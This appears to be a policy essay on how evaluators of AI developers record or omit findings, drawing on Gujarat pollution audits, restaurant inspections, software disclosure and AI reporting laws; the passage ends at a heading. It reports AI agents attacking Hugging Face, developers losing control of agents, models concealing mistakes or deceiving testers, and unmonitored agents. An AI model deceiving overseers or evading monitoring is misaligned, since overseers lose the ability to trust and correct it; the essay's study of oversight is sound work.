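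A developer could promise by contract not to punish employees for what they tell an approved evaluator in good faith, with exceptions for deliberate leaks and crimes. The contract could also let the evaluator report any breach of that promise. Engineers would then have some protection even if the evaluator wrote down a hazard they described.

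## What leads an auditor to leave a finding out?

Even if the engineer in the invented example speaks freely, the evaluator has to decide whether to write the concern down. The developer may have chosen the evaluator, may be paying for the audit, and can deny the evaluator access next year.

A developer's choice of evaluator can affect the record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators record 90, 60 and 30 percent of borderline concerns. If someone else assigned evaluators at random, an average of 60 percent would go on record. A developer that has read their earlier reports can pick the most lenient evaluator and get 30 percent, without asking anyone to leave anything out. The other two then have a reason to become more lenient. Differences of this size are realistic, since federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did.

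### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how well this worked and tested an alternative. The experiment ran alongside the one on extra inspections described earlier.

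The state's High Court had introduced the audits in 1996, with rules that looked strict. An auditor visited each plant three times a year and sent its pollution readings to the regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants that disclosed their audit fees paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave most only a cursory review.

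The researchers took all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
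- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

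Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the change.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the difference look larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14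 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. When they found pollution just above the limit, fewer than 10 percent were. Honest auditing therefore reduced pollution in a place where a regulator was willing to act on the results. The experiment doesn't show what honest reports would achieve without such a regulator, and most AI auditors work without one.

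#### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Auditors who got higher pay without checks could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors facing checks would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. If auditors were randomly assigned but the fee was too low, it wouldn't cover the cost of proper measurements.

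The bonuses started a year later than the rest, which provides some evidence about their effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing, and something else might have changed then.

An AI evaluator that refuses a developer's money has adopted part of one of the four reforms tested in Gujarat. Refusing the money is probably worth doing, but the Gujarat result doesn't show that it would make much difference without the other reforms.

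The experiment also exposes a weakness in rules that require auditors to write everything down. Gujarat's auditors filled in a standard form, and many of the numbers on it were false. The colleges could catch the false numbers by measuring the same chimney again a couple of weeks later. Nobody can repeat a conversation that way, so a second evaluator checking whether an AI evaluator had left out an engineer's remark would have to question the same engineer, who might by then have forgotten it or decided not to mention it.

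### Who pays, who returns and who asks

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite this case as a reason to study what such auditors report. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The auditors checked whether the factories followed their customers' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

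| Circumstance | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the customer | 8% fewer |
| Somebody on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | About 2% more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

These figures compare audits of the same factory at different times. They also account for the usual fall in violations from one audit to the next, so the second row doesn't simply reflect factories fixing problems.

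The effect of payment is much smaller than the problem in Gujarat. One reason may be that the customers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit was less free to shop around for a lenient auditor. If so, letting a factory choose its auditor may do more harm than letting it pay for the audit. This is a guess, because Short and colleagues included payment as a control variable, and it was not randomly assigned.

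In the study, specific training was associated with more recorded violations, but a graduate degree made no clear difference. The study had no repeat inspections to compare with the audits, so it doesn't show whether teams that recorded more violations were more thorough or just fussier.

The result for female auditors may partly reflect who workers are willing to talk to. Auditors told the researchers that most workers in these factories were women, who spoke more openly to other women, while male managers could find it hard to open up to female auditors. AI companies employ a different mix of people, but an engineer's candour may also depend on who is asking and on what the evaluator does with the answer.

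### The second visit

Inspectors can miss things on a return visit even if the firm neither chose nor paid them. Florida's restaurant inspectors work for the state and arrive unannounced. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) covers more than 400,000 of their inspections. Inspectors new to a restaurant recorded an average of 9.4 violations, 27 percent more than inspectors who had been there before. The count fell sharply when the same inspector came back, changed little on later visits, and rose again when a new inspector took over.

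Part of the gap arises because inspectors look for different things. After adjusting for this, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector recorded 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. The gap remained when they focused on changes of inspector caused by staff leaving or joining the agency, which had little to do with how clean a particular restaurant was.

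Bribery is an unlikely explanation. Only 1.6 percent of regular inspections led to a fine, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount. A restaurant willing to pay a bribe would also have had good reason to offer it on the first visit. Jin and Lee instead suggest that restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and concentrate on that, and that returning inspectors look hardest where they found problems last time.

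Embedded evaluators are likely to have the same habits. An evaluator who found flaws in a developer's safety tests in October may spend November on those tests and never ask how older agents send their logs. The developer's staff will also have learned which questions to prepare for. This can happen even if the two sides never become friendly.

Replacing the whole team each time would slow the audit, since a newcomer to an AI company may need weeks to understand its systems. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books, and suggest that longer assignments may suit such work. An evaluator could instead add one new person to an experienced team and have that person search for problems before reading the team's earlier notes.

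### When a finding costs the firm too much

An auditor may leave out a finding because they have too little reason to record it, or because recording it would hurt the firm more than they think the firm deserves.

San Diego scores restaurant inspections out of 100 and requires most restaurants to display a letter grade. A 90 earns an A and an 89 earns a B. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found 703 establishments with a score of 90 and two with 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. One possible explanation comes from an inspector who told a newspaper in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but "I usually warn somebody at that point." If the inspector saw enough to justify an 89 but recorded a 90, at least one violation became an off-the-record finding.

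New York began posting letter grades in July 2010. Higher scores are worse on its scale, and 13 points is the highest score that still earns an A.

| Score | Inspections before grading | Inspections after grading |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1,424 | 3,923 |
| 14 | 1,784 | 1,416 |

The two periods differ in length, but row 13 went from being a little less common than row 14 before grading to almost three times as common afterwards.

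Ho acknowledges that restaurants may innocently clean up just enough to earn an A. The count of scores can't rule this out, because there were no independent measurements like those the colleges took in Gujarat. Average scores in New York got slightly worse over the period, though, so the grades don't seem to have made restaurants cleaner in general. San Diego restaurants could also pay for another inspection, but too few did to explain the gap between 89 and 90. Leniency by inspectors seems a more likely explanation, because in grading systems where they can deduct either two or four points for the same violation, restaurants close to a better grade have been more likely to lose only two, even compared with cleaner restaurants.

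These inspectors were public employees, so auditors can be tempted to leave out a finding even when the firm doesn't pay them. The temptation arises because a single point, from 89 to 90, changes the sign in the window.

AI rules could easily attach a severe consequence to a single rating. Suppose a law required a developer to shut down its internal agents whenever an evaluator recorded a "critical" gap in monitoring. An evaluator who found a gap affecting 2 percent of agents might think a shutdown absurd and record the gap as "moderate", or just mention it to the manager and leave it out of the report. The stricter law would then result in a less complete record.

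There is still evidence that fines and publicity improve behaviour, but a regulator can lose some of the benefit if the same person observes the problem and triggers the penalty. The evaluator could record that 2 percent of agents were running unmonitored on a given date, and someone else could decide whether that was critical. The San Diego data give some support for keeping such detail. Almost every restaurant had the same letter grade, but a restaurant's earlier numerical score still explained about a quarter of the variation in its next one.

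### How independent are the AI evaluators?

Developers choose their evaluators, and American policy may give them even more say. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that the White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself, and that a race is under way to decide who will serve as the outside evaluators. An evaluator that hopes to be chosen has some reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Gujarat's old audits worked this way, since a polluting plant could point to a report that listed it as compliant.

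Evaluators seem to have dealt with financial pressure better than with other pressures. According to Curi, METR has said it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. Transluce and its staff are accepting no payment from OpenAI for their pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and a temporary workspace. The table compares Transluce's terms with those in Gujarat.

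| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | OpenAI agrees to the assessment and approves the staff |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | OpenAI pays no fee but covers some costs |
| Who repeats the auditor's work? | Almost nobody | Independent colleges, for 20% of readings | The announcement describes no repeat assessment |

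Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access, and it will write its first report before the terms of the fuller assessment planned for 2027 are settled. Even with no fee at stake, a nonprofit may care a great deal about that assessment because it can't study OpenAI's internal evaluations anywhere else.

OpenAI approves individual evaluators and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable when outsiders will read its most sensitive files. But OpenAI could also use this power to reject somebody known for blunt reports, and "confidentiality" is broad enough to serve as the stated reason. Transluce could report any rejections of its staff, without naming them, alongside the requests for access that OpenAI declines.

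People also move between evaluators and developers, and have friends and family on both sides. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

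An auditor who has worked at Anthropic will know where a monitoring gap might be and which answers sound rehearsed. But the same person may have former colleagues whose work is under review, and may own shares in the company. An evaluator can keep the expertise by assigning that person to a different developer for a while, though this may not always be practical with so few large developers.

These pressures are not evidence that METR, Transluce or any other evaluator named here has left out a finding. METR has publicly questioned Anthropic's description of the pace of its research and disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had removed, both of which an evaluator anxious to please the company would probably have avoided.

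Evaluators also set rules for themselves. Transluce publishes an Independence and Transparency Policy, and METR refuses money from frontier companies, which serves a similar purpose. Outsiders can object if an evaluator openly breaks such rules. But Gujarat's rules on rotation and decertification had little effect while hardly anyone repeated the auditors' readings. Outsiders can't tell from a funding policy whether an evaluator heard about a monitoring gap and decided not to write it down.

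## What do other developers and the public lose when a finding stays private?

An evaluator could record the monitoring gap in the invented example, check that the developer has closed it, and never tell anyone else. The hazard at that company would be gone, but other people who could have used the finding would never learn of it.

When a finding stays private, other developers miss a warning about a problem they may share. For example, a second company may also launch agents through an older system that sends no logs to its monitors, and its staff could check for this in a day if they knew to look. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Publicity can also deter other firms, as OSHA's press releases seem to have done, but a warning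 is useful even to developers that have no reason to fear bad publicity.

When findings stay private, researchers can't count how often a hazard occurs. An evaluator who finds a gap in one developer's monitoring doesn't know whether that team made a mistake or the whole industry builds its monitoring badly. If evaluators have checked six developers and found the gap at four, the problem is clearly common, but nobody can see this if each result is kept private. Researchers also need the clean results, because four published findings could come from checks of six developers or of sixty.

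When a finding stays private, customers, legislators and courts know less about the developer. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers can't tell which one fixes hazards faster. A court can demand a private record, but usually only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

Finally, Cotra points out that when evaluators publish only a verdict, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they investigated well, and easier for companies to get away with using overly friendly evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, which developers publish to document their models. Developers had done 68 percent of the evaluations themselves, and some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

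| What people lose | If a regulator gets the private record | If other developers get it | If the evaluator publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning to other developers | Restored if the regulator passes it on | Restored | Restored |
| A count of how common the hazard is | The regulator can count and publish totals | Those who share can count | Restored if clean results appear too |
| Evidence for judging the developer | The regulator can act, but customers still can't compare | Still lost | Restored |
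| Evidence for judging the auditor | The regulator can judge | Mostly still lost | Restored if the evidence and methods appear too |

Sharing findings privately among developers would be enough to spread a warning, but Cotra reports that people have tried this between AI labs and found it very difficult. A neutral body might do better by passing on findings the way NASA passes on pilots' reports, with the names removed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that label each flaw report and send it to whoever subscribes to that label. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports about one of its models, and a government agency might subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

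### Coordinated disclosure in software

Researchers who find software security flaws have faced the same choice for decades. They can tell only the vendor, which may then do nothing, or publish at once and inform attackers too. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor a fixed period to repair it, and publishes when the patch is ready or the period ends. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes such reports to vendors, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

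*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus to measure how vendors respond when a flaw is made public. Publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched faster when the flaw was severe or the disclosure came from CERT. Researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so part of the difference between published and unpublished flaws may reflect the flaws themselves.

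Publishing a flaw can speed up the patch and still increase the number of attacks. Suppose a vendor has a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw is secret, so the average wait is 100 days. Publication raises the daily chance to 2.5 percent and cuts the average wait to 40 days. If attackers who already know the flaw strike twice a day while it is secret, users suffer 200 attacks on average before the patch. If publication raises the rate to four attacks a day, they suffer 160. At ten a day, they suffer 400. In this example, publication reduces attacks only if it multiplies the daily rate by less than 2.5.

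A disclosure deadline is meant to make the vendor fix a flaw sooner, while it is still secret. In the model Arora, Telang and Xu present in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a vendor left to itself usually patches more slowly than is best for society, and a shorter deadline pushes it to patch faster. Giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

### Where the comparison with software fails

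The monitoring gap is similar to an ordinary software flaw. Engineers can connect the missing logs and an evaluator can test the connection, so a repair deadline would suit it well.

A model's learned behaviour is harder to repair than a software bug. If a model deceives its testers, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining might reduce the deception from 5 percent of tests to 1 percent without ending it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) treats it as an open question whether developers can "patch" models at all. Even without a patch, the evaluator could publish at the deadline what the developer has changed and how often the behaviour still occurs.

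One technique may also work against many models. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), organisations that receive a flaw report don't pass it on by default, so whoever finds the flaw must contact every affected developer. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If ten developers each have a 95 percent chance of keeping the secret until the deadline, the chance that all ten do so is about 60 percent. Some developers may also have released their models for download, and they can't repair copies that other people already hold.

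A developer that runs a model on its own computers can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while many software users never install a patch. But outsiders often can't tell which version they are using, and they may be unable to reproduce the flaw after an unannounced update. An evaluator's dated record might then be the best evidence that the flaw existed.

Software vendors take disclosure deadlines seriously because an independent researcher can publish when the deadline expires. Embedded evaluators lack that freedom. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce work under contracts that let developers remove confidential details or ask for their removal. To set a credible deadline, they would have to agree with the developer in advance on what they may publish if the developer misses it.

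### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed borrowing three practices from software security. Evaluators would submit flaw reports in a standard format that developers can check and reproduce. Developers would run programmes for disclosing flaws and coordinating the response to those that affect many models. They would also offer safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who test models in good faith. Embedded evaluators already have permission to test, so they would gain most from the first two practices.

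*FLARE-AI*, the follow-up project, surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Nine systems allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

Their reporting tool lets someone fill in one form with six required fields and send it to several developers, coordinators and databases. It doesn't store the report by default, since a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

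Many AI companies have no suitable channel for receiving such a report. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no disclosure channel and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Violations of ordinary security goals were in scope 91 percent of the time, but jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) only 27 percent. The sample includes many companies that build apps or data tools, so these figures may not describe the leading developers.

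Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that in September 2026 OpenAI adopted a broader process for disclosing its own incidents. Any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally involving other organisations, will take longer. The company may publish an early notice and hold back details, and it says it favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

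The six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day included models concealing their mistakes. The earliest dated from the previous October, so other developers had gone almost a year without a warning about it. The disclosure process is voluntary and concerns model misbehaviour, so it might not cover a monitoring gap that no model had yet exploited.

### Do developers act on published findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for signs that developers had responded to outside evaluators. Its researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning they were based on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might show a credible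 hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

Developers had not responded adequately to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. An adequate response required the developer to publicly document a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

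The study counts a developer as not having responded if it fixed a problem quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, so the 86 percent is not an estimate of how many hazards developers left unrepaired. If developers had privately fixed 60 of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they would have dealt with 85 of the 179, or nearly half, and the study's result would be the same. Some private fixes certainly exist, since Brundage and colleagues describe developers fixing issues that government testers found.

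The public evidence also has gaps, since a developer's announcement of a new safeguard doesn't prove that the safeguard works. The study covers only published findings, so it can't show whether developers respond better or worse to private ones.

It does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer acted on a published finding, so publishing the finding gives them only part of what they need to judge the developer. The Belfer Center study recommends formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up. A developer could, with little effort, state publicly which findings it had fixed, disputed or decided to leave alone.

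Arora and colleagues' result may not carry over to AI for a related reason. Customers press a software vendor for a patch when they know attackers can use the flaw against them. A report that a model sometimes deceives its testers may not worry customers in the same way.

### The case against publication

Some details are too dangerous to publish. Suppose an evaluator finds a technique that gets most leading models to help with biological weapons, and no developer knows how to block it. Publishing the technique would give attackers a working method without speeding up a fix. Waiting 90 days to publish wouldn't help, because the technique might still work then. The evaluator should tell the affected developers and the relevant government bodies, and keep the method secret for as long as it works. The public has a strong interest in knowing that the weakness exists, but almost none in knowing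 how to exploit it.

Findings can also be wrong. If 80 percent of an embedded evaluator's early concerns are correct, publishing 50 of them immediately means making ten false accusations, and the corrections will probably attract less attention than the accusations did. An evaluator who has to publish quickly may also not record tentative concerns, which are often the ones worth investigating. A private record lets the evaluator write concerns down early, correct them, and publish only those that hold up.

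Even accurate findings can mislead readers. A rival that disclosed no incidents might not have looked for any, but after OpenAI disclosed its six, someone could easily have concluded that the rival's models were safer. Voluntary publication can therefore put the companies that search hardest and report most honestly at a disadvantage, and a company that expects this has a reason to let evaluators see less.

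Reassuring findings can mislead too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that does nothing dangerous when it can only answer questions might behave differently as an agent with tools and hours to work, but a reader may learn only that it passed a safety test. Brundage and colleagues argue that such evidence takes expertise to interpret, which is one reason public transparency can't replace auditing.

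These are strong reasons to withhold methods, wait until someone has checked a finding, and explain what a test can show, but much weaker reasons to keep the existence of a confirmed finding secret permanently.

### What an evaluator can publish without the dangerous details

Since 2025, Project Zero has announced flaws about a week after reporting them to the vendor. The announcement names the vendor and the affected product and gives the date the deadline expires, but doesn't yet include technical details. Outsiders can then see whether the vendor meets the deadline, and attackers learn little.

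An AI evaluator could do the same with the monitoring gap. While the gap was open, the evaluator might publish only this: "We reported a problem with monitoring coverage on 3 March. The developer promised a repair by 17 March and has not completed it." Once the developer had finished the repair and the evaluator had tested it, the final report could explain that the gap affected agents launched through an older system, which other developers need to know to check their own systems.

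If a company has only one system of a certain kind, even a vague notice may tell attackers where to look. The evaluator may then have to wait, or publish only the number of open findings and how long each has been open. A government body that sees findings from several companies can hide more identifying details by combining them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, combines results from two years of model testing.

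Developers already publish a good deal about dangerous subjects. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described testing three models for chemical and biological misuse. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. If one company could safely publish a detail about its testing, the others probably could have too.

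Evaluators can also be partly open about their methods. For its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR published a methodology appendix but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra, who writes as an insider, thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as those who wrote it. Other researchers can test that claim by reading the report and disagreeing with it, which they could not do if it were private.

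## What do AI laws and agreements require to be recorded?

An evaluator's contract determines most of what goes into an audit report, but it can't override the developer's legal duties. As of December 2026, the main duties come from the EU's AI Act, California's *SB 53*, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Six large companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

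The reporting duties fall on developers, not on evaluators. They cover the gravest incidents and leave most other concerns to people's judgment.

| | EU | California | New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer write? | Reports on serious incidents and on each model's risks | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Much the same as in California | A roadmap for safety controls |
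| Who receives incident reports? | The EU's AI Office | The state Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not specified |
| How soon? | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days | 72 hours | Not specified |
| What does the public see? | Some summaries | Framework and model reports, with redactions, and yearly incident totals | Much the same, with yearly totals from 2028 | The roadmap |
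| What can an official settle in conversation? | Whether to demand documents, access or changes | Whether to sue | Whether to sue | Nearly everything |

### The EU's structured dialogue

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can add other models based on their capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

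The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers. It can demand documents, or access to a model so that its staff or independent experts can evaluate it. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also require a developer to meet its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has already raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.

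Before making any of these demands, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. European law leaves the most room for informal handling at this stage. Article 93 doesn't require anyone to take minutes of the dialogue or announce that it took place. If the developer agrees during the dialogue to close a monitoring gap, the AI Office can drop the matter.

If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission may also issue a decision that makes the commitment binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. The decision gives the developer some assurance that the case is over and gives the Commission a written commitment that a new official can look up. The unrecorded promise in the invented example provided neither. But the Commission doesn't have to use this power, so an official who prefers an informal agreement can still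 accept one.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for breaching the act, refusing a demand, or giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a request for documents. The AI Office therefore has the kind of last resort that Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulators need for persuasion to work.

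There seems to be no published decision yet that shows how the AI Office combines dialogue with these powers, but the rules for formal proceedings are getting more detailed. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft regulation on how the Commission would select independent experts and protect developers' rights before fining them. Under the draft, a decision demanding access to a model would have to specify the technical means, the components and the conditions. A developer could cite that decision if officials later asked for more, whereas one that gave in during a dialogue might have no similar document to cite.

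### What Europe's voluntary code adds

Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, though signing it isn't conclusive proof. Those who don't sign have to show compliance another way.

Signatories to the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* provide much of their documentation only on request. Under the code, the AI Office must give the legal basis and purpose of a request for model documentation, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its task. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so a finding that reaches the AI Office this way is recorded but not published.

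Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model's risks and how they have dealt with them. They generally have to involve independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. If an evaluator has written a report, the signatory must attach or link to it, as far as confidentiality allows. This requirement doesn't cover off-the-record findings, because there is nothing to attach. Signatories must publish a summary of their own report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

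The code has tighter rules for serious incidents. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. These follow-up reports would help officials notice a stalled repair. But a gap that an evaluator finds before it has harmed anyone is usually a hazard, not a serious incident, so these rules usually wouldn't apply to it.

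### What California and New York want in writing

Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must say how much outside evaluators were involved, but don't have to list the evaluators' findings separately. A developer could therefore report that METR had examined its model without mentioning every weakness METR had pointed out.

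Neither California nor New York requires a developer to hire an auditor. The California State Assembly considered a version of SB 53 in July 2025 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final act does not include them. Third-party review of the developer's safety plan was also an original aim of New York's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Under both final laws, a developer only has to explain how it approaches the use of third parties.

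That explanation can still have legal force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. If the framework promised to log every evaluator's concern and check the fix, failing to do so would be a violation. A vague framework creates few such duties, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep it vague.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. METR and Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to describe redactions. But the legal rule covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the acts, not an evaluator's report.

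Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Some officials therefore get information about models that Transluce may not write about publicly. But the summaries come from the developer, and neither act requires it to attach an outside evaluator's notes.

#### Which incidents count

The two states define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same way. The term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control over the model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, provided the deception shows a materially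 increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called the omission a mistake. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

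The state has since had to seek information about such events by other means. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

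If most of those 80 events injured nobody and did not involve the kind of deception SB 53 covers, the law did not require OpenAI to report them as critical safety incidents. An investigator who wants details must then know what to ask for and may have to go to court to get them.

Both acts also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's presumptive threshold. A developer that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside them. The Commission can designate such a model under EU law, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the definition.

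#### How soon, and what happens if nobody reports

California gives the developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. The second condition makes it harder to delay reporting by keeping an internal investigation open. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

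A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These amounts are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the publicity of a lawsuit may deter it more than the penalty. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. Watchdog groups can complain, as the Midas Project did in September when it said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

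New York may fill some gaps later, since its new office can write rules that require further reporting or publication, including on what happened after an incident. The office is part of the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, so its staff will have colleagues with long experience of confidential findings.

### An incident that nobody can agree to keep informal

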